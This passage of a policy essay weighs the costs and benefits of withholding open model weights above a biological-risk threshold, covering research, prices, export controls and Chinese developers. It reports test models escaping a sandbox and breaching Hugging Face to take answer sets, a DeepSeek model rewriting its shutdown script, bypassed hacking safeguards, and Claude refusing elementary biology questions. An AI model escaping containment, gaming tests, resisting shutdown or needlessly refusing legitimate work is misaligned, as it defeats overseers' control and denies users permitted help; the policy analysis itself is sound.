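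Most published estimates cover the whole benefit of openness. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies examine the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they use related estimates, such as a forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent of GDP worldwide in the long run. That forecast covers every kind of open-source software, so it doesn't measure the loss from withholding a few AI models.

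### Research that needs the weights

Some research works well with a closed model. A researcher can show that a model is able to do something at all, or ask it for a solution that others can check, without knowing how it works inside (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*).

Closed models are harder to measure or compare because the company can change or retire them. On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat that part of the work. Researchers also can't tell whether an answer reflects the model or the hidden instructions and filters around it. Companies could fix much of this by keeping exact versions available for years, but Michaelov and colleagues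 know of none that promises to.

Researchers cannot do mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, through an ordinary hosted service, which returns only text. They look for the internal signals that correspond to an idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists steering a model's behaviour, monitoring it, and erasing a concept from it among the uses of such findings. Some questions require the training data or code as well as the weights.

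According to a count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 percent. Some of the latter work also needs access to model weights. For example, OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss involved retraining the model, and an outsider could repeat it only on a model with public weights.

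Scientists in general use open models a great deal. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0 percent used an open-weight one. Among those that used several families, 87.2 percent included at least one open-weight model. These figures don't show how many papers needed an open model. A paper that compares models will often include an open one for breadth, and some of the others could have used a closed model.

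Which models scientists choose matters more for the tripwire than the totals do. Alibaba's Qwen family made up half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers. Moonshot's Kimi family appeared in only 19 of those 16,125 papers, and in 4.8 percent of the papers that compared several families. Kimi K3 came out just after the count ended, so the family's share may have grown since, but during the count most scientists were not using the largest open models.

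*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study, supports the same conclusion. It examined about half a million papers that cited AI models of every kind, including those that classify images or predict the shapes of proteins. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. But in 2024 nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters, and in every field the typical model was at least three years old when the paper appeared. A rule that withheld only the strongest language models would affect almost none of this work.

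Scientists who use small models may be limiting the impact of their work. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjustment for field and year. But well-funded teams can afford both larger models and more ambitious projects, so model size may not be the cause.

Safety research is the part of science most likely to suffer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Many useful experiments can be done on weaker models. The largest model in the *Deep Ignorance* study of data filtering, for example, had 6.9 billion parameters. But researchers can't use weak models to study behaviours that appear only in strong ones, and those behaviours matter most to people who share Greenblatt's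 fear of AI takeover.

Structured access could preserve much of this work if the developer let researchers inspect and retrain the model on its machines, but it would not preserve their independence. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) found that papers whose authors acknowledged cloud credits from industry were less likely to use open-weight models. This is only a correlation, but it fits the worry that a company offering free access influences which models researchers study.

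### Prices and competition

The best economic evidence comes from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, although they cost on average six times as much as open ones. New open models typically matched the best closed models on standard tests within three to six months.

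Nagle and Yue then estimated what users would have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on the tests. If every user had switched where one existed, average prices would have fallen by about 70 percent. They applied that reduction to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion and got $24.8 billion in unrealised savings for 2025.

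That large figure measures what people could gain by using open models more. To estimate what they already gained, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more users of open models would have paid if they had had to use the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The difference was only 1.0 to 3.5 percent of total spending, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, as many of those users could have switched to small, cheap closed models.

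The smaller figure is closer to the cost of withholding weights, and it still covers all open models, not just those above the tripwire. It also leaves out a good deal:

- It covers paid use through hosts, so it misses companies that run models on their own machines.
- It leaves out retrained models and the knowledge that other developers gain from a release.
- It takes the prices of closed models as given, although companies without open rivals might charge more.

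The data are also old by the standards of this market. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor who writes Tunguz, reports that open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in a more recent snapshot. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they can switch models easily, and Nagle and Yue estimate that the service handles only about 1 percent of the market. Even so, the realised savings have probably grown well beyond the 2025 estimate. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle hopes that the Linux Foundation's community will help turn the unused value into real savings. He is the foundation's advising chief economist, so he isn't neutral, but his own figure for the realised value is modest.

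Weaker open models would preserve much of the price competition. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness, described the open models then available as already viable for most uses of AI. If that was right, a business that sorts invoices or answers customers' questions could keep using a 2025 open model for years. Competition would weaken mainly for the hardest work, such as long programming tasks, where companies with closed models would compete only with each other.

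### Hospitals, public bodies and underserved countries

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' records without sending them to anyone. A public body can do the same with tax or police files, and a clinic with unreliable internet can keep working when the connection fails. Tse and colleagues list these benefits, along with the freedom to adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect, but don't measure them.

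Evidence from healthcare is limited. *Position* (2025), a paper on open and closed language models in healthcare, found that the number of open models surged after 2023, mostly because people fine-tuned existing ones. By 2024, however, closed models were getting more attention in research papers. Neither trend shows how many hospitals need to run a model themselves or how capable that model must be.

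Most of the privacy benefit does not require the strongest model. Summarising a discharge letter takes no knowledge of how to grow a virus, so a model with dangerous biology filtered out would serve nearly every ward. Offline use also favours small models, because a rural clinic can't afford the machines that the largest ones need. Infectious-disease units are the exception, because they handle confidential records and also ask the questions that a filtered model is meant to be unable to answer.

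The argument that open weights benefit underserved countries concerns control over models as well as their quality. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found in 104,226 papers that researchers in the Global South use AI models at least as readily as others do. But the share of their AI-related papers that relied on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10.0 percent, the highest of any group. Researchers in China had the lowest share. Dunivin similarly estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions have 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Withholding weights would therefore affect countries unevenly, and much of the loss would fall outside the countries where the closed models are made.

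Access to a closed model can end abruptly, as it did in June 2026. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. Anthropic switched both models off after the order of 12 June and had restored Fable 5 to some users by early July, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. An institution running its own copy of an open model would have kept its access. Some countries have no official access to begin with. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one of the biology users Anthropic banned had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers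 in the United States.

A weaker open model is a good safeguard against suddenly losing access to the best closed model, since an institution can fall back on an open one that is a year or two old. Developers can also adapt it to a neglected language. Structured access helps much less, because the provider or its government can withdraw it too.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose investigators switched to an open model after closed ones blocked their work.

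The attack began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, with their safety guardrails switched off, in an environment with one restricted connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that connection, got out, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that they broke in over about four days and took parts of three collections of solutions to a different test.

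According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. The staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, which set off the safeguards of the closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

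Running the model in-house had another advantage. The log contained stolen passwords and access keys, and none of them left the company.

People drew different lessons from the episode. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. He proposed looser filters on closed models, which would make open weights less necessary. Hugging Face's disclosure is more cautious than either statement. It calls the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack.

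Hugging Face might have been able to use a closed model if it had arranged approved access beforehand, but it would still have had to send live credentials to another company during the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted defenders, through programmes that SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* identifies as Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing.

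The case is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they control, but it does little to show that they need one above a biological tripwire, since reading server logs doesn't require virology. A version of GLM-5.2 without dangerous biological knowledge would probably have done just as well. The risk to defenders comes from a rule that withholds the whole model because of that knowledge. A precautionary rule would probably have kept GLM-5.2 private, leaving Hugging Face with a weaker model.

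A closer parallel in biology would be a public-health laboratory facing an unfamiliar outbreak. Its staff would be in a hurry, their samples would come from identifiable patients, and their questions about how the pathogen spreads would resemble an attacker's. A filtered open model would also fail here, because it would lack the knowledge the laboratory needs. The laboratory would have to use an unrestricted model, either with public weights or through access the developer had approved in advance.

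### When filters stop legitimate biology

Closed models block some legitimate biology questions, even elementary ones. In July 2026 users posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5 declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and to list open questions in cancer research. The model's notice described its safeguards as "intentionally broad right now", NDTV Profit reports.

Working scientists have run into the same thing. The researcher behind bede.im (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, describes Claude Opus refusing test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September he and a colleague, a molecular biologist, asked several models about a laboratory method that removes human DNA from a patient's sample so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity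 grounds. The colleague, who had written the question, graded the other answers:

| Model and effort setting | Grade | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | Refused | About half the cost of DeepSeek's answer |

The test used one question and one judge, and Kimi K3 scored only 75 percent at the same effort setting as Claude, so the results can't be used to rank the models. But a closed model did refuse an ordinary clinical question that open models answered well. The older Opus 5, which is also closed, answered it too, so the refusal came from a choice about safeguards and not from the weights being closed.

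Companies can correct much of this themselves. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August Anthropic had changed Fable 5 to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests. This would make a large difference to people who use a model all day. As a hypothetical example, if a filter wrongly blocked 2 percent of legitimate requests, a biologist who sent 100 of them would have an 87 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Cutting the rate by 85 percent, to 0.3 percent, would lower that chance to 26 percent.

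Fable 5 still blocked virology and toxicology. A purely technical fix is unlikely in those fields because legitimate and dangerous questions overlap, and an attacker can split a project into tasks that each look innocent. A filter that never obstructed a virologist would let some dangerous work through. Virologists and toxicologists therefore have the strongest claim to a model without filters, but their fields are also where releasing one publicly carries the most risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much research the filters have delayed or prevented.

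### What each substitute would preserve

The table compares four substitutes for publishing a model above the tripwire. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Benefit | Weaker open models | Open models with dangerous data filtered out | Structured access | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science that uses AI as a tool | Nearly all | Nearly all, outside biology | Some, if versions stay fixed | Nearly all |
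| Safety and interpretability research | Much, but not on behaviour unique to the strongest models | Nearly all | Much, for approved researchers | Much, but the findings come late |
| Low prices and competition | Much at first, less as the gap grows | Nearly all | Little | Much |
| Privacy and offline use | Most | Nearly all, outside infectious disease | Little | Most |
| Neglected languages and countries | Most at first | Nearly all | Little | Most |
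| Response to cyberattacks | Some, since attackers may have stronger models | Nearly all | Much, with approval beforehand | Some |
| Virology and toxicology | Some | Little | Much, for approved laboratories | Depends on when defences improve |

A filtered open model combined with structured access for biologists would preserve almost everything, except for laboratories that the developer doesn't approve or serve.

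But the column for filtered models assumes that the filter works, and so far researchers have shown lasting effects only in small models. A filtered frontier model might therefore fail its worst-case test and stay closed too. The public would then have to rely on weaker open models, the only substitute in the table that needs neither new technology nor a developer's permission.

Delaying release preserves its value only if the weights have a realistic chance of being published later. Unless the developer names a condition for publishing them, such as better DNA screening, the delay could be permanent.

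### If every frontier model crosses the tripwire

The tests may rule out open release for every new frontier model, rather than only the occasional one this comparison has assumed so far. Anthropic already applies its precautionary approach even to its small Haiku 5.5. The reasoning that helps a model debug a program also helps it troubleshoot an experiment, so once the best models have crossed a fixed threshold, nearly every later one will too, unless developers deliberately remove their models' knowledge of biology.

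A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, adds to this loss because it stays the same even after public models offer the same help as the model being tested.

A permanent limit on open models would cost little at first and more every year. Suppose that open models normally trail closed ones by L months, and that closed models reach the limit at month zero. If no open model may pass the limit, then after t months the best open model trails the frontier by

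**the larger of L and t**

If open models normally lag the frontier by eight months, roughly CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rule would change nothing for the first eight months. After a year, open models would be 12 months behind, four more than usual. After three years, they would be 36 months behind, 28 more than usual. The formula assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, but it shows how an exception for a few dangerous models can become a general rule against open models near the frontier.

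The date when a limit would start to hold back open models depends on the standard of proof. If the limit were the level that OpenAI first treated as High, as a precaution, that date would be July 2025, and the best open model would be three years behind by July 2028. If the rule required a demonstrated capability, the limit might not have held back any open model yet, because no published test shows that one has crossed it.

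A growing gap between closed and open models would hurt some people much sooner than others. Most scientists already work with models that are at least three years old, so they would hardly notice for some time. Safety researchers would be studying models that no longer resembled the ones people feared. Defenders like Hugging Face would face attackers with stolen, jailbroken or privately built models far more capable than any the defenders could run. Businesses and governments would depend on a handful of suppliers for the best models.

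In the break-even calculation, which uses invented figures, public weights were worth 50,000 lives-equivalent a year and other access preserved 40,000 of them, so withholding lost 10,000. If the gap reduced the preserved part to 20,000, the loss would triple to 30,000 a year. With 100 attackers and an added success rate of 0.1 percent, withholding would then be justified only if each successful attack killed more than 300,000 people, up from 100,000. But stronger models might also give attackers more help, so the larger loss would not necessarily favour release.

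A rule could limit this drift by restricting only models that have demonstrated a dangerous capability and by allowing the release of filtered versions that stay below the threshold. The restriction on each model could also expire after a set period unless a fresh assessment found that the model would still add serious risk. An expiry date would limit how far open models could fall behind and give governments a deadline for improving the defences that make a later release safer.

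## Whether a condition works when other developers release

A limit on open models deprives the public of more benefits each year, and it protects people only while nobody else publishes an equally capable model. Companies in the United States and China can now build such models, so a condition that applies only to one country's companies may achieve very little.

### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave this objection its usual form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Estimating marginal risk requires identifying the threat, the risk without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that an open model adds risk, the difficulty of defending against the added risk, and the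 assumptions behind the estimate. They found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open models for biological weapons and several other dangers.

In the break-even formula, Δp is how much public weights raise each attacker's chance of success. If an equally capable model is already public, attackers can use that one. Δp for a second model is then close to zero, so withholding it would save almost no lives.

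But by the same reasoning, withholding a model does less harm when a similar one is already public. Hospitals and safety researchers can use the public model, so most of the loss falls on the developer that kept its weights private and lost customers to a rival. Two models are also rarely equal in every respect. A second model that does as well on tests but needs a quarter of the memory will reach people who couldn't run the first.

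The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, took a similar view in 2024. It advised the government to monitor the most capable open models but not to restrict them yet. Agencies would keep evaluating open and closed models, using information from developers, platforms and auditors, and would build the capacity to respond if a model presented an unacceptable risk. This approach suits dangers that a government can still reduce after seeing the evidence, so it is a poor fit for open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

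### Small steps and first releases

Critics reply that small additions compound. Suppose a regulator ignores any release that raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth or less compared with the best public model. If the chance starts at 1 percent and every release raises it by a tenth, then after n releases it is

**1% × 1.1ⁿ**

The chance passes 2 percent after eight releases. After 25 it passes 10 percent, Karnofsky's illustrative limit, and the regulator has approved every step.

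A fixed baseline would catch this, and a rule could use both comparisons. Testers would compare a model with what was available in a fixed year to decide whether it is dangerous, and with today's public models to decide whether withholding it would still help.

The marginal-risk argument can't justify the first release at a new level of capability, because no equal model is public yet. A developer may say that a rival is about to publish one, but withholding would still prevent any harm in the meantime. And if every developer publishes because it expects the others to, they will bring about the releases they expected.

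Some proposals also compare a new model with closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. This saves effort, but it is safe only while the best closed models are below the tripwire. Once they have crossed it, an open model could be well behind them and still be past the tripwire.

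### How far behind open models are

Closed models usually reach a new level of capability before open ones, which gives defenders some warning of what will soon be public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports several later estimates, which the table lists alongside those from the American and British testing institutes.

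| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models in general | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
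| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier, if current curbs continue to bite | Up to 9 months |

None of these estimates is specific to biology. The lag may also be growing, which Tom's Hardware attributes to tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and to stronger defences against distillation.

If closed models had crossed the tripwire by July 2025, when OpenAI first treated one as High, a lag of four to nine months means that equally capable open models appeared between November 2025 and April 2026. In that case, any extra time the lag gave defenders has run out. If the first model to cross was instead Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, open models would match it between late summer 2026 and early 2027.

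In biology such a lag covers only a small part of the work. If defenders start when the first closed model crosses, need T months to build a defence, and open models follow after L months, the public is exposed for

**T − L months**

Suppose a country starts work on a DNA screening law when the first closed model crosses the capability threshold, and needs two years to pass and enforce it. If open-weight models cross the threshold four months after the closed model, the public would be exposed for 20 months before the law is enforced. If they cross it nine months after, the public would be exposed for 15 months. For defences that take five years, the difference hardly matters. A lag helps most when defenders started before the first closed model crossed the threshold.

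### Kimi K3 and the Chinese developers

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or pulled ahead by December 2025. Leading Western companies were keeping their best models closed. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* notes that even Meta, long the strongest advocate of open weights, released its most capable model without open weights.

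Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, Axios reports. If an American rule had stopped an American company from releasing a model of that ability, anyone could still have downloaded a similar one from China. A rule that covers only American developers could therefore have most of the drawbacks of a condition on release without providing much of the protection.

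Since then, however, several Chinese developers have become more cautious, and it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese companies will publish whatever they build. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These companies were responding to concerns about hacking and to proposed Chinese export controls, but Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' biological ability would "soon" reach a harmful level too.

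### What a partial rule can achieve

The value of a condition that binds only some developers depends on how many others remain free to publish. Suppose n unbound developers can build a model past the tripwire, and each publishes one at an average rate of r a year, independently of the others. The average wait for the first release is

**1 ÷ (n × r) years**

The table uses an invented rate of 0.3 a year.

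| Developers free to publish | Average wait for the first release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months |
| 9 | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 13 months |
| 1 | 40 months |

If one developer out of ten withholds its model, the first release comes about two weeks later, compared with about nine months later if seven do. Each developer that joins adds more delay than the one before, so the last few matter most, and some of them are likely to be in China. This also means that a promise to withhold can look pointless to the company making it even when it is worthwhile as part of a group.

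### Ways to make a condition bind

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Developers that make them, while they keep them | All other developers |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based | Developers that stay out of the EU, and people with private copies |
| US state laws | Large developers whose models used the most computing power | Developers that train with less, including the Chinese ones so far |
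| American export controls | Buyers of advanced chips, and companies with unpublished weights | Anyone using weights that are already public |
| China's draft export controls | Chinese developers of the largest or highest-ranked models | Developers of smaller models, and users of weights already public |
| Bans on use by US firms | Law-abiding American businesses | Attackers, and everyone abroad |
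| Duties on hosting platforms | People who download models openly or rent computers to run them | People with private copies, and users of platforms abroad |
| Global testing agreement | Developers in the countries that join | Developers elsewhere, and any that cheat |

### Promises and escape clauses

Karnofsky's escape clause frees a careful developer from its promise if careless ones go ahead. This makes sense for each company, since stopping alone may only let a rival take the market. But if every company has such a clause, a single careless release could free all of them from their promises.

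Anthropic's experience shows how competition weakens such promises. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise is therefore weakest when competitors are close, which is also when a company is most tempted to take risks.

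Developers should find it easier to keep a promise to withhold weights than a promise to pause, because they can still sell access to the model. DeepSeek's new policy, published in summary on 3 December, requires separate approvals for a hosted service and an open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. This shows how much safer a model can be when its developer hosts it, although the test wasn't about weapons.

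DeepSeek assesses each model separately for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its planned checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open models but trails the leading closed ones. DeepSeek assesses the threats further, needs its ethics committee's approval and may release the model in stages.
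- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must confirm a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights. Otherwise, it can delay the release, substitute another model or limit some abilities.

DeepSeek's policy is the kind of release condition Karnofsky had in mind, and it comes from one of the best-known developers of open models. But the level it assigns to a model depends on what other companies have released. If open models stay months behind closed ones, few DeepSeek models will reach L3, even if they have crossed the tripwire. Whenever a rival publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model can fall to L1 despite being more dangerous than the last. The policy also refers to red lines from a separate Chinese framework, so its value depends on how strictly DeepSeek applies them at the two lower levels.

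DeepSeek makes these decisions itself, and Chinese developers have given outsiders little evidence for checking such decisions. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a SemiAnalysis count from October 2026 that found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Competition is also a problem. If DeepSeek withheld its best weights, customers who need to keep their data in-house could turn to Alibaba, Moonshot and others, according to Inc. Russia.

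A narrower escape clause would be harder to abuse. A developer could publish a model that crosses the tripwire only if an equally dangerous one were already available for download, not just expected. An outside tester would have to confirm this by giving both models the same further training and the same weapons-related tests.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. The largest Chinese models were trained with about twice that many, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the EU's stricter rules can apply to leading Chinese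 open models.

According to Tse and colleagues, developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become its legal provider, with duties of their own. But the Act doesn't require official approval before release. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but a withdrawal order can't recover weights that people have already downloaded. A developer outside Europe could also decline to offer its model there, and Europeans could still find the file.

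American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't prevent them from releasing a dangerous model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have exceeded that threshold by 20 October 2026, so the law didn't cover any of the leading Chinese open models. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

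The federal government relies more on informal pressure. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A federal law that required a licence to publish weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but he thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections.

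### American export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The public file is a poor chokepoint because American export rules exclude published information, as Lawfare explains. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models but, as *The Open Weight Paradox* notes, exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them worldwide. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

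The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied export controls to hosted models. Khawam writes that it covered access by any foreign person, and that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 within days and promoted its "borderless" access. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the models it competed with, but the order did not affect it.

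Chips are a better point of control, because developers need them before they have a model to release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, since its own chip production is limited. He adds that distillation partly gets around this limit by letting a company build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Tom's Hardware gives his argument some support, citing a report that Z.AI recently postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

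These measures delay dangerous open models but don't stop a Chinese company that eventually builds one from publishing it. Just Security similarly argues that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread innovation around the world. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips, which could make the American controls less effective.

### China's draft controls

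China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if it meets any of three thresholds:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, use or safety.

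Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but no model from DeepSeek or Z.AI was when the draft appeared. The proposal doesn't cover weights that are already public, so ChinaTalk thinks developers have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. Developers could also build models just under the threshold. The public consultation was due to close on 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

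China's draft export controls would give Beijing a legal way to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights abroad, which no American rule can do. But their three thresholds measure size, computing power and rank, not weapons capability, so a small model with dangerous biological knowledge could escape controls that cover large harmless ones. China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the ministry also plans easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If officials grant those licences without testing the models, the controls will do little about biological risk.

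Although the scheme's rules are still pending, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open releases. If so, the government will at least learn about some of these releases in advance, while it could still ask for a test.

### Bans on use and duties on platforms

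As Amodei argues, banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers from using them. It would mainly deprive law-abiding businesses of cheaper models.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also opposes a general ban on open models, but he would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He disputes the claim that attackers would download them anyway. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, as other laws do with stolen credit cards, and ordinary users would find them much less attractive.

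His argument works best for the largest models and the least capable attackers. Even at four bits per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. A lone novice would probably have to rent machines from a company that could refuse to run banned models, while a state or a rich criminal group could buy its own.

Platforms would also have to recognise a banned model after someone had altered and renamed it. Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and described moderating models as one of the hardest problems platforms have faced. A model can contain prohibited material, but it is also a general tool with many legitimate uses, so a platform can't always judge it by inspecting the file. It would be easier to block versions that a government had already tested and named. Even then, people could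 use a Chinese site such as ModelScope or share the file privately.

### An agreement that includes China

MacCarthy thinks the main gap is in jurisdiction, and that only international cooperation can close it. The United States and China already cooperate against child abuse networks and online fraud, despite their disputes. He thinks they could also cooperate on AI if the shared interest is clear, narrow and technical. Amodei, who favours much tougher chip policies towards China, also thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

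The United States could offer access to its market in return. MacCarthy would require every capable model sold there, foreign or domestic, open or closed, to meet American safety rules. He argues that the government gave up an incentive for China to agree when it left open models out of its testing programme. That incentive would be stronger for companies that sell hosted access or want American business customers than for a developer that releases its weights for free and has little American revenue to lose.

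China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which could lead to common tests. Chinese developers have also begun to describe biological red lines in terms similar to American companies' thresholds. An agreement on testing would still need a common limit and some way to stop the release of a model that exceeded it. It would also have to include other countries whose developers can publish capable models, or models that China and the United States had agreed to withhold could be released from one of those countries.

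A breach would be easier to detect than a secret weapons programme, because anyone can see when a company publishes its weights. But published weights can't be recalled, so inspectors would need to verify the tests before release. They would need access to unpublished models, which Beijing might be reluctant to give. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. Each government might therefore let its own institute test its companies' models, using methods both governments had agreed on, and share the results but not the weights.
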